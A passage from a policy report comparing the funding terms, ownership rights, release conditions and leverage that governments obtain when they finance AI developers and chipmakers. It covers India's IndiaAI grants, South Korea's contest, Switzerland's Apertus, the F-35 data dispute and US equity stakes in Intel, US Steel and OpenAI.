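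If the weights are open, the levy may have no revenue to apply to. Another company can host the model without owing the state anything, and it can offer free access to attract customers for its other products. Even if it charges, it can undercut the developer by the amount of the levy. A hosting clause like Falcon 180B's would help, but only against companies that the state or developer can find and sue. A share of the developer's total revenue, including revenue from later models, would be more reliable than a levy on one model.

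### Who gets the rights when a defence ministry pays

US defence contracts deal with software in more detail than launch aid does. The developer normally keeps ownership, and the government receives a licence. Under long-standing procurement rules, the breadth of that licence depends mainly on who paid for development.

| Who paid | Default rights | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited rights | Use, alter or publish the software for any purpose, and let anyone else do so |
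| Both | Government purpose rights | Use and alter it, and give it to other contractors for government work but not for commercial use |
| The developer alone | Restricted rights | Run it on a limited number of computers, keep backups and share it with a few contractors |
| Usually the developer, for a product it also sells to the public | The developer's commercial licence | Whatever the licence allows, plus any extra rights it negotiates |

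Government purpose rights normally become unlimited rights after five years, unless the two sides agree on a different period. Similar rules cover technical data, such as repair manuals and drawings, but the government's rights are called limited rights where the developer paid for all the development.

A government that pays 5% of the cost of a software program gets the same default rights as one that pays 95%. But the rules apply separately to each part that can stand alone, so a developer can pay for the most valuable part itself and give the government only restricted rights in it. Research that a contractor charges to its general overheads also counts as privately funded, even though the government may pay much of that overhead through its contracts.

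For frontier AI, the commercial licence will usually apply, because developers sell the same models to the public. If the government pays to adapt a model for military use, it might get broader rights in the adaptation, but those rights would be of little use without the underlying weights. Lawyers could also argue about whether weights count as software or as data, since the rules predate today's models.

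Rights are also of little practical use if the government never receives the software, as with hosted access, where the developer delivers neither the source code nor the weights. A contract therefore has to require the developer to deliver the source code or weights as well as license their use.

Unlimited rights let the government use and share the software, which could lower the price by creating competition. But even these rights don't let it decide who else can buy the software from the developer or what they pay. A government that wants to veto sales has to write that power into the contract or rely on export law.

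### The F-35's missing data

The F-35 fighter falls between an airliner and a software product. Lockheed Martin builds it for the United States and its allies, and it runs on millions of lines of code. The US government paid for most of its development but failed to obtain all the technical data it needed to maintain the aircraft.

In 2023 GAO reported that the military services' limited access to technical data hindered repairs and made them depend heavily on contractors. That March, only about 55% of the American fleet could fly at least one of its missions. The lack of data was one of several causes, along with shortages of spare parts and delays in setting up repair depots. Frank Kendall, then the secretary of the US Air Force, called the failure to get the data a serious mistake. He blamed an earlier policy that gave the winning contractor responsibility for a weapon throughout its life,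 which he said created a perpetual monopoly.

This is Grossman and Hart's problem on a very large scale. The government could have bargained for the data while companies were competing for the contract. Once the government depended on the F-35, Lockheed Martin had little reason to give up the data cheaply, and the government could hardly buy a similar aircraft elsewhere.

The government had more success when it could still withhold acceptance or payment. From July 2023 it refused to accept new F-35s with upgraded computers because their software wasn't ready. A year later it began accepting them with an interim version suitable for training, but held back about $5 million per aircraft until Lockheed Martin delivered the rest. Withholding the money gave the company a reason to finish the software, but it was still late.

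Allied governments have even less control. Turkey helped finance the F-35 programme and made parts for it, but the United States removed Turkey in 2019 after it bought a Russian air defence system. Turkey says it had paid about $1.4 billion, but none of its F-35s left the United States.

In March 2025 some European politicians worried that the United States could switch off their F-35s remotely. The programme office denied that the aircraft had a kill switch. But the United States could still put pressure on its allies by withholding updates, threat data or spare parts, without which an F-35 would gradually become less useful. A state that holds a copy of a model's weights is in a somewhat better position, because the model will keep working as well as it did at first. The state will still fall behind if the developer stops supplying new versions.

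### An Airbus for AI

The *Airbus for AI* proposal of August 2025 is meant to avoid this kind of dependence. Tan and colleagues want middle powers such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the UK to combine their existing efforts in a "Public AI Company". Each country would contribute a company or public laboratory, and together these would share compute, train base models and offer one product. National bodies would then adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines operate aircraft from a common manufacturer.

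Tan and colleagues' first argument for the plan is that spending $30 million on a public model or $500 million on a data centre isn't enough to compete with the leading American and Chinese developers. National laboratories and companies also compete with one another for funding and prestige, so governments have to bring them together. A base model suits this kind of cooperation because one country's use doesn't leave less for the others. The members could pay for it once and each keep a version that no foreign supplier can withdraw.

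The company could start without an expensive frontier model. Tan and colleagues estimate that ten people could produce a first product in three months, using existing open models and about $150,000 of GPU time. If nobody wanted it, the governments would lose very little. Tan and colleagues also propose milestones and a planned shutdown if the company fails, which the Airbus governments could have used for the A380.

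The plan works well for hosted access. A government with its own national operator could set prices for hospitals, refuse certain uses and keep the service running during a dispute with Washington. But it would control only its own operator, so a use that one country refused would be available from another unless the members agreed common rules. Giving every operator the base weights would also make the weights only as secure as the least careful operator keeps them.

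AI work is harder to divide among countries than Airbus's production was. In Social Europe's *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* (2025), Diane Coyle, one of the four people behind the proposal, says that Airbus satisfied national politicians by spreading production among the participating countries. The proposal sensibly rejects permanent national quotas because they would slow the company down, but it isn't clear what would then keep governments paying for a training run in another country's data centre.

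Governments also have less influence over the customers than they did in the 1960s, when the buyers were mostly national airlines and armed forces. AI has hundreds of millions of users, and Tan and colleagues accept that this makes demand harder to organise. They suggest that governments commit public services to buying the models, which would bring in some revenue but wouldn't win over the general public. In mid-2025 Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France.

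Open release would weaken the business further. In a later version of the idea, published in Dhaka Courier, the joint laboratory would train a family of open-source base models. Anyone could then host them, including the American cloud companies that the plan is meant to compete with. The original proposal acknowledges this difficulty, calling open source "a mode of production, not a business model".

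The company's managers would make commercial decisions based on customers' needs, "not political favor". That is probably necessary for success, but it leaves the governments with little direct say over price. An appendix suggests that a country could get around this by treating its national operator as a public utility. A regulator would limit the operator's prices, require affordable access for everyone and order independent safety audits, while allowing it a set return on its investment in compute. This would give the state real control over the operator, but only through regulation, which each country would have to decide whether to adopt.

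The financial argument is weaker now than when Tan and colleagues made it. They wrote that speculative investment in training frontier models had begun to taper, and counted over $18 billion in public AI infrastructure commitments across the G7 in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round alone was almost seven times that amount. Their claim that a consortium would "immediately become a global contender" looks optimistic.

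Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can't match the United States or China across the whole AI industry and shouldn't try to become self-sufficient. Leicht has also argued for negotiating reliable access to American models, but he accepts that a country needs its own frontier model if such models are decisive for security and access to American ones is unreliable. He thinks the evidence for both is growing. If he is right, the plan's main weakness is that it starts too small.

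Some developers have combined without a state consortium. In April 2026 the Canadian company Cohere announced a partnership with Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026). On 2 December, seven European countries launched a project closer to the proposal, the European Future AI Initiative. A consortium of states will own its non-profit laboratory, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help, and the governments are considering adding 100 million GPU-hours a year. At the $1.50 an hour implied by the *Airbus for AI* estimate, those hours would be worth about $150 million a year.

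The laboratory will work on more than chatbots, including models of the physical world and tools for scientific research. Its founders favour open science but also hope to create companies from the results. They haven't yet set the licences for its models and weights, so the governments can still decide how much control to keep before anything is released.

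## What do publicly funded AI programmes require in return?

The founders of the European Future AI Initiative still have to choose its licences. Other governments have already provided chips and money on terms that are at least partly public, and India's terms are among the best documented.

### What India's call for proposals requires

In January 2025 India's IT ministry invited start-ups, researchers and companies to propose foundation models. It received 506 proposals in three phases, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 models to support, including eight small language models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

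Developers have to train their models on Indian datasets. MeitY judges each proposal on the team, the technical plan, the timetable, the likely uses and the finances. It also requires "ethical compliance", which means obeying India's data protection and IT laws and taking steps against bias, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Developers already had to obey those laws, so only the work on bias is new. MeitY created an IndiaAI Safety Institute in the same announcement, but did not make the institute's approval a condition of funding or release.

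In India, the developer keeps the intellectual property and the government gets a perpetual licence to use the model for public purposes, according to domain-b's *India gets into AI mode, plans to build own LLM* and the text of the call reproduced by Janmabhumi. Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* quotes Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, as saying that companies could make money from their models while the government kept "full autonomy to use it for public good". The licence is close to American government purpose rights. It should let a ministry use a model without paying a licence fee, but it doesn't limit what the developer charges a private hospital or which foreign customers it accepts. The licence is also useful only if the government has the weights or the developer agrees to host the model for it.

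India's government gives developers grants or compute credits as they reach milestones, and equity funding later, according to IndiaAI's *Information webinar on call for proposals for India's foundation AI models*. The IT ministry (MeitY) can therefore withhold support from a developer that falls behind. Each successful applicant signs a funding or investment agreement. The government has not published these agreements, so it is unclear whether they let it reclaim its money, restrict foreign sales or require developers to publish their models' weights.

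Indian officials can set much tighter terms when they buy a model for the government's own use. A call from iDEX, the defence ministry's innovation scheme, describes a foundation model for the navy that must run on isolated networks and have an auditable supply chain. One clause reserves exclusive ownership of the source code, training data, training pipelines and weights.

### How much of the computing bill India pays

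Officially, the Indian government pays up to 40% of compute costs for eligible users, though reports disagree about the share. MeitY announced the 40% rule in January 2025 and repeated it to parliament in March, in *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025).

Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* relays a different account, which an unnamed source gave to the news site Moneycontrol. The source said the government paid 100% for companies training foundation models, and that the 40% rule applied to other work, such as running finished models. A government background note, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026), then gave a third figure of up to 25%, through a mix of grants and equity.

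The figures for Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, help to explain the difference. The government gave it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, according to IndianStartupNews' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. In MeitY's tender, the lowest six-month price for one of these chips was ₹139 an hour. Six months is about 4,380 hours, so the full bill should have been roughly:

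*4,096 × 4,380 × ₹139 ≈ ₹249 crore*

Outlook Business puts the cost of Sarvam's project at ₹246.71 crore and the subsidy at ₹98.68 crore, or 40%. But the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts Sarvam's financial and compute support at ₹246.72 crore (about $26.7 million), which would cover the full cost.

The 40% and 100% figures could therefore both be right. The state may have paid for everything, treated 40% as a subsidy and taken a claim on the company in return for the rest. This is only an inference, because the agreement isn't public, and it doesn't explain the 25% figure.

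### Sarvam's debentures

The state has a claim on Sarvam through compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt securities that must eventually turn into shares. In June 2026 the Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, reported that Sarvam had issued them to the government in return for compute. The newspaper expected them to convert into 1–2% of the company during a $300 million funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion.

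At that valuation, the ₹148 crore left after a 40% subsidy would buy about 1.1% of Sarvam, and the full bill before the subsidy would buy about 1.8%. Both are within the expected range, so the size of the stake doesn't show how much of the support converts into equity.

No public report has confirmed the conversion. On 7 July, Raj still called the stake a proposal in *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor* that Nvidia joined a $75 million extension of the round in August. But the government did not announce that it had become a shareholder.

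A stake of 1–2% would give the government little say. The IT company HCLTech paid $150 million for 10.46% of Sarvam, according to Mint's *Sarvam raises $234 million to further India's sovereign AI play*. The official quoted by The Economic Times said only that public support should be reflected in some form of "value capture", and did not claim that the stake would bring influence.

Two technology executives told Raj they wanted clear and transparent rules for such support. A third, Jaspreet Bindra, said state shareholdings should be the exception and India should give shared infrastructure priority over backing selected companies. The call for rules is reasonable, since the same ministry would own part of one start-up and decide how many subsidised chips its competitors get.

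### The dispute over Chinese models

In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that sells access to Google's Gemma and to three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Critics objected that Sarvam, which the government had chosen to build an Indian model, was now selling access to Chinese ones.

Later that month S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, said that hosting open-weight models did not violate the IndiaAI Mission's principles or misuse its incentives (Aryan, 2026, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*). He said Sarvam's work on its own models was separate and that AI companies needed revenue. NDTV reports that Sarvam had told the government about the platform, and that government bodies also use open-weight models to keep their data in India.

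Krishnan's answer makes sense if the state was paying only to develop Indian models. A Chinese model that runs on an Indian server doesn't have to send users' data to China. But the episode suggests that the programme gives the state little say over a company's other products. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Sarvam seems to have kept the residual right to decide what else it sells.

The ministry also had a reason to avoid a dispute with Sarvam. It was still supporting the company's work on a trillion-parameter model that the ministry wanted, and cutting that support would have endangered the model.

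Krishnan said that state support had so far covered only training, and that the ministry was working on a way to support inference, the running of finished models. Companies already in the programme wouldn't have to reapply. Unless the new rules forbid it, Sarvam could then use subsidised chips to sell access to Chinese models. The ministry could forbid this much more easily before it hands out the new support than afterwards.

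### Soket AI's convertible funding

Soket AI is a smaller start-up that had no revenue in its latest published accounts. On 1 December 2026 it announced a seed round of $27 million. The Indian government is providing $21 million of this, nearly 78%, according to Mint. The money will turn into shares when the company holds its next priced round, at an agreed discount to that round's valuation. Mint doesn't give the size of the discount.

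If the state invests *I* at a discount *d*, and the company is worth *V* after the next round, the state's share will be roughly:

*share = I / ((1 − d) × V)*

Soket's chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, says he is discussing a next round of $250 million to $300 million. If the discount is 20% and this round values Soket at $1 billion, the state would get about 2.6% of the company. It would get about 26% if the large round fell through and a small one valued Soket at $100 million. The state supplied more than three-quarters of the seed money, but it will get a large stake only if other investors put a low value on the company.

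The $21 million may also largely overlap with money the government had already approved. In February 2026 the government told parliament that it had approved ₹177.08 crore for Soket (about $19 million at the exchange rate Mint uses), including ₹162.47 crore for compute.

On the day it announced its seed round, Soket published the weights of EKA-1, a model it is developing for fields including banking, cybersecurity and defence (Abrar, 2026, *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI*). The state's future shares can't give it control over copies that people have already downloaded, but they might give it a say over later models, such as the 120-billion-parameter one that Soket plans to release in early 2027.

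### Which Indian developers depend on the state

In theory, the state should be able to demand the most from developers with the least funding from other investors. Sarvam has raised nearly $300 million, Avataar AI about $55 million and Gnani.ai less than $20 million, according to the Financial Express. Soket and Gan.ai had each raised a few million dollars before Soket's latest round.

BharatGen, an academic consortium, depends mainly on public money. The government awarded it ₹989 crore (about $107 million) in 2025, according to Business Today's *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1500 cr boost* (2025). That is four times the support Sarvam received, so the state probably has more influence over BharatGen than over any of the start-ups.

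None of the Indian models is at the frontier. Sarvam's largest has 105 billion parameters, and the company claims it matches or beats some larger reasoning models on certain tests. Soket trained EKA-1 on about 7.5 trillion tokens, according to ETV Bharat's *IndiaAI Mission Releaseas Indigenous Foundation Models EKA-1, Dhīr 2B And Dhīr 5B* (2026). Upperwal puts its core research and development cost at $7 million to $8 million, which is about what OpenAI earns in three hours at the rate it reported in March 2026.

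### South Korea's elimination rounds

South Korea makes developers compete to keep state support. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build foundation models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. It offered them chips, data and help with recruitment, worth about ₩530 billion in total (roughly $390 million at the time), according to press reports. The ministry planned to review the teams about every six months and cut their number to two by 2027.

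The developers keep their models, but the ministry wanted other Korean companies to be able to build on them. All five teams had published weights by the first review in January 2026.

The teams also had to build their models independently, and they soon disagreed about what this meant. On 1 January the head of another start-up, Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Upstage showed its training records to outside experts the next day, and the head of Sionic AI later apologised.

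A more serious complaint concerned Naver Cloud, whose model used a vision encoder from the Chinese company Alibaba to turn images into a form a language model can process. Naver acknowledged this but argued that the encoder was replaceable and that it had built the core of the model itself.

The ministry decided that a team must at least start with untrained weights and train them itself. Naver had used Alibaba's trained weights for the encoder, so it failed the independence test even though its overall score was in the top four. NC AI was eliminated because of its score. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage stayed in.

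The ministry could carry out its threat because it had other teams to support. The chance that the state will withhold support, *t* in the leverage formula, is much higher for one of five competitors than for a single national champion. Open release also helped because outsiders could compare the published weights with those of foreign models. But the ministry decided exactly what independence meant only after the teams had built their models. A clearer rule at the start would have been fairer to Naver.

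The ministry then reopened the competition for one more place, which weakened the effect of the eliminations. Naver declined to apply again, and in February the ministry chose a start-up called Motif Technologies.

The Korean models are probably the closest to the frontier of any produced by the programmes compared here. In January 2026, LG's K-EXAONE ranked seventh among open-weight models on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but it was still well behind the leading closed models.

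The contest gives the state strong influence over who develops the models and how, but only while developers want to keep competing. Its main criteria, performance and independence, don't determine what a winner can charge or whom it can sell to.

### Switzerland's Apertus

In Switzerland, public institutions built the model themselves. ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal technical university in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens using Alps, a public supercomputer. The wider Swiss AI Initiative had about CHF 20 million in funding and more than 10 million GPU-hours.

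As owners of the model, the Swiss institutions could have charged for it or restricted its use. Instead, they released it under the Apache 2.0 licence and published the training code and data preparation methods. Like the Emirati developer of Falcon 40B, they gave up control over price and customers because they wanted people to use the model.

The developers kept more control over the training data. They used only public material and left out text from websites that had told AI companies not to collect it, even if the text was gathered before the owners objected. They also advise users to download a filter every six months that removes personal data from the model's answers when people have asked for that data to be deleted. But users who run their own copies can ignore this advice.

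When Apertus came out, its larger version performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama 3 models from the previous year, so it was not a frontier model. Its developers mainly wanted to show that a capable model could be fully open and respect data owners' wishes.

### The EU's compute rules and Frontier AI Initiative

The European Union gives start-ups and small companies free use of public supercomputers through its AI Factories. They can apply for up to 5,000 GPU-hours to try out an idea, up to 50,000 for a larger project, or more through a slower procedure. They must be based in the EU or another participating country and report on what they did. These conditions are light, but the amounts are also small. Sarvam received almost 18 million GPU-hours, about 360 times the 50,000-hour limit.

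In 2024, the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge gave each of its four winners €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. In return, the winners had to release the model under an open licence that allowed at least non-commercial use, or publish their research findings.

This let a company publish a paper without releasing its weights. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, went further than required by releasing its 30-billion-parameter model under a licence that also allows commercial use. The model specialises in European languages, especially smaller ones, and is far behind frontier models in general ability.

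The Frontier AI Initiative is meant to be much more ambitious. France, Germany and the European Commission planned it as a public-private non-profit, to launch in early 2026. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, welcomed the plan in *Frontier AI initiative*. It said that the cost of developing a frontier model was growing 3.5-fold a year, and that by 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to train one. The European Future AI Initiative has a similar non-profit structure, but its private partners provide only €160 million a year.

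The plan CFG describes would also hand successful projects to private companies once "private capital can take over". This would be risky for the participating governments, because a new company would have its own investors and might no longer need public support. The governments would have their best chance to agree terms on access, price and safety before they transfer the weights and research team, much as Oxford agreed terms with AstraZeneca. CFG asks for strong security and effective management of intellectual property, but the founders have yet to settle who will own what.

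### Canada, the UK and Japan

In December 2024 the Canadian government offered up to C$240 million (about $170 million) to Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere was to spend the money on compute in a new Canadian data centre. This requirement resembles the Airbus governments' rules on where the work should go, since it brings investment to Canada but leaves Cohere free to choose its customers and prices.

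Cohere keeps its models, which are useful to businesses but not at the frontier. It has published the weights of several, usually for non-commercial use, and charges companies that want to use them commercially. In August 2025 it signed a memorandum with the government on using AI in public services, but this was not a purchase contract. The government hasn't published the full funding agreement, so it is unclear whether Canada could recover its money if Cohere moved abroad or merged with a foreign company.

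The UK's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support the country's AI companies and research. In 2025 it committed up to £8 million to one of its first projects, OpenBind, which is producing data on how drugs bind to proteins. The data could be valuable for AI, but OpenBind is not a general-purpose model. The unit can also invest in companies, but it hasn't published standard terms on price, customers or release. The unit's effect on frontier AI has been small so far.

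Japan started its programme, GENIAC, in February 2024. The economy ministry and its research funding agency, NEDO, help developers pay for compute and expect them to share what they learn with one another. The developers keep their models and mostly decide how to release them. For example, the University of Tokyo's team released Tanuki-8x8B under Apache 2.0, while Preferred Elements restricted PLaMo-100B to non-commercial use.

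GENIAC supported ten projects in its first cycle, 20 in its second and 24 in its third. Several developers, including Stockmark and Turing, have won support more than once. The hope of another award, *F* in the leverage formula, gives developers a reason to cooperate after the current one ends. But the models are mainly for Japanese and specialised uses. Tanuki's developers compared it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already well behind the frontier when Tanuki came out in August 2024.

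### The terms compared

In the table, "undisclosed" means that public announcements and press reports don't settle the point, though a contract may. The last column covers sanctions the funder could use against the developer.

| Programme | Sum or compute | Owner of the model | Release | State's right to use it | Limits on sale | Safety duties | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
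| India: Sarvam | 4,096 H100s for six months; ₹246.72 crore in all | Sarvam | Open weights, but any duty undisclosed | Perpetual licence for public purposes | Undisclosed | Data law and bias | Loss of later instalments; clawback undisclosed |
| India: Soket | ₹177.08 crore approved; $21 million convertible | Soket | Open weights, but any duty undisclosed | Perpetual licence for public purposes | Undisclosed | Data law and bias | Loss of later instalments; clawback undisclosed |
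| South Korea | About ₩530 billion for all teams | Developer | Open weights | Same as other users; extra rights undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Elimination |
| Switzerland: Apertus | Over 10 million GPU-hours and about CHF 20 million for the wider initiative | Public institutions | Apache 2.0 | Same as anyone's | None | Data rules in training; output filter advised | Not applicable |
| EU: Large AI Grand Challenge | €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours per winner | Developer | Open for non-commercial use, or published research | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
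| European Future AI Initiative | €800 million from private partners over five years | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| UK: Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million in all | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Canada: Cohere | Up to C$240 million | Cohere | Cohere decides | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
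| Japan: GENIAC | Subsidised compute, varying by project | Developer | Varies by developer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

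## Does owning shares give a state a say in how AI is used?

India's debentures would give its government one or two percent of Sarvam. The US government already owns nearly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, and in 2026 it discussed taking a stake in OpenAI. Owning shares may give a government more say than giving grants, but how much depends on the rights attached to the shares. The US government gave up most of those rights when it bought into Intel.

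### What a share carries

A company's ordinary shareholders elect its directors and vote on major changes such as a merger. They don't usually vote on products, prices or customers, which managers mostly decide under the directors' supervision. A state with 5% of the votes could change how a developer sells its models only if other shareholders helped it replace the directors, or if the managers agreed to the change.

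A seat on the board gives a state earlier warning of decisions and lets it take part in the discussion. But even directors appointed by a ministry owe their duties to the company, so they can't simply pass on its secrets or vote for a policy that harms it. Shareholders without a seat see much less, though in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, they can ask to inspect some records if they have a proper reason.

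A state can also negotiate a veto over specified decisions, often through a golden share, which carries the veto regardless of the size of the state's financial stake. The state can use a veto without other shareholders' support, but only to block decisions. For example, it could stop the sale of a developer to a foreign company, but it couldn't make the developer give hospitals a discount.

Ordinary shareholders' votes give them even less influence than usual at several leading AI companies. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes, which give them majority control. A government that owned 5% of each company probably couldn't elect a director whom the foundation or the founders opposed.

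### How Intel's grants became shares

In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion under the CHIPS Act for factories in the United States, payable as Intel met project milestones. Intel had received only $2.2 billion when President Trump returned to office, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). Trump disliked the act, and Intel badly needed the money.

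Documents from a shareholder's lawsuit show how the government pressed Intel to accept its terms. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that on 18 August 2025 a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer said that the board could refuse but that refusing would have consequences, and that the directors should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". This account comes from Intel's record of the call, and neither side answered the newspaper's questions about it. The board wanted to renegotiate the terms but accepted them, and Intel signed on 22 August. About 72% of the grant was still unpaid, so the government still had most of the money to withhold.

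Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), an investor filing dated 22 August, sets out the deal. The government would pay Intel $8.87 billion it had already awarded, made up of $5.695 billion from the original grant and $3.175 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence. In return, Intel would issue 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each. The shares were worth about $10.7 billion at the market price. The Commerce Department would get 274.6 million of them at closing, and the other 158.7 million would stay in escrow until the government made the Secure Enclave payments.

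Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* notes that Intel described the government's holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. Commerce must vote for the directors and proposals that Intel's board recommends and against any others. It can vote differently if the law requires it, and as it likes on proposals that would breach the agreement, stop Intel from fulfilling it, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

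The state's votes therefore mostly strengthen Intel's existing management. Semafor points out that this makes it harder for activist investors, who buy shares to push for changes, to win a vote. Intel also warned investors that the arrangement would reduce other shareholders' influence. A government would need to be able to vote against managers if it wanted to push them towards safer or cheaper products.

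One term does give Intel a strong reason to keep its foundry business, the part that makes chips for other companies. Commerce received a five-year warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of that business. At Intel's share price of $62.54 on 1 December 2026, using the warrant would have brought the government a paper gain of about $10.2 billion, largely at other shareholders' expense. The warrant gives the government no say over which chips the foundries make or who buys them.

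The escrow terms are less sensible. If the government hasn't made all the Secure Enclave payments when the programme ends, it still gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for nothing, whatever the reason, and Intel cancels the other half. Let *P* be the share price. By paying, the government spends $20 for a share worth *P*. By not paying, it gets half a share free. Counting only the shares, it does better by not paying when:

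*P / 2 > P − 20*, or *P < $40*

Intel's price was well below $40 when it signed. It has since risen far enough to give the government a financial reason to pay.

### The conditions the government gave up

The government also released Intel from many of the conditions on its grant. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists which conditions were dropped and which remained.

| Subject | Original grant agreement | After the deal |
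|---|---|---|
| Payment | As Intel met milestones | Remaining $5.695 billion at once |
| Profit | A share of each project's free cash flow above set thresholds | None, apart from the state's shares |
| Workforce | Policies agreed with Commerce | Only what the law requires |
| Dividends and buybacks | Wider limits on payments to shareholders | Intel can't use CHIPS Act money for them |
| Chipmaking in certain foreign countries | Limits on expansion | Same limits |
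| Joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Restricted | Restricted |

The profit-sharing rule was meant to give taxpayers something back if a factory did much better than forecast. Commerce's general rules for the programme limited the amount it could recover to 75% of a grant, which would have been about $5.9 billion for Intel. The shares have been a much better investment so far. They were worth $27.1 billion on 1 December 2026, down from $61.7 billion on 30 June.

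However, the deal seems to give the government less control over Intel than the grant it replaced. The government had been able to withhold money at each milestone, and it gave this up for shares that it must vote as the board recommends. It can still demand repayment if Intel breaks the remaining rules, most of which come from the CHIPS Act itself, including ten-year limits on expansion in China and other countries of concern. Officials could drop the conditions their own department had negotiated but not those Congress had written into the act. A legislature that wants AI developers to keep to a funding condition after a change of government should therefore put it in the statute.

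Intel's sale of a 10% stake to the US government may not be legal. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's directors and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in March 2026 (The D&O Diary, 2026). The case moved to federal court in April (Bloomberg Law, *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026). The government relies on wording in the CHIPS Act that lets it enter into "transactions as may be necessary". The Council on Foreign Relations says earlier governments used such laws for grants and loans that left ownership unchanged, though it warns against dismissing equity stakes altogether.

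Intel was the largest of many such deals. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals involving shares or warrants, worth around $30 billion. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, could be next, but The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that Nvidia has had no comparable grants for the government to convert into shares. The government would have to use other powers, such as export licences, to put pressure on Nvidia.

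### The veto over US Steel

The US government has a much stronger say at US Steel, where it paid nothing. Nippon Steel of Japan needed the president's approval, on national security grounds, to buy the company. Trump approved the purchase in June 2025 in return for a golden share for the government. The share pays no dividend, but it lets the government appoint one director and stop US Steel from cutting its promised investment, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transferring production abroad or closing certain plants early.

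The government soon used the share to threaten US Steel. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use his veto, according to press reports, and the company reversed its decision before Trump formally did so. The threat was believable because the government would have lost nothing by carrying it out, unlike a threat to withhold a grant.

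A golden share in an AI developer could give the government a veto over decisions such as publishing a model's weights, moving them abroad or selling the company. The veto would be most useful before a release. The government would decide what to use it for, and a later administration could use it for quite different purposes. At US Steel, Trump holds the golden share's powers while he is president, and two government departments take them over afterwards.

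European governments would need to be more careful, because the EU's Court of Justice has struck down several golden shares for discouraging investment from other member states. In 2002 it let Belgium keep golden shares in two energy companies, because the government could intervene only to protect energy supplies and had to do so within strict time limits. A narrow veto over the security of model weights might pass a similar test, but a general right to approve a developer's decisions probably wouldn't.

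### OpenAI's offer and Sanders's bill

In June 2026 Trump confirmed that his administration was discussing a stake in OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI* says the company might donate shares to a public wealth fund, an idea its chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised with the administration in 2025. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested a 5% stake. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, which retells that report, values the stake at $42.6 billion. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would be worth $62.5 billion.

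*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) also reports that Altman wanted other leading developers to give 5%. It is unclear whether Google or Meta would agree. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration at that point. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Boston 25 News) reports that in October Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a fund of its own, subject to its stockholders' approval. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at its listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, but the government would get neither money nor votes from them.

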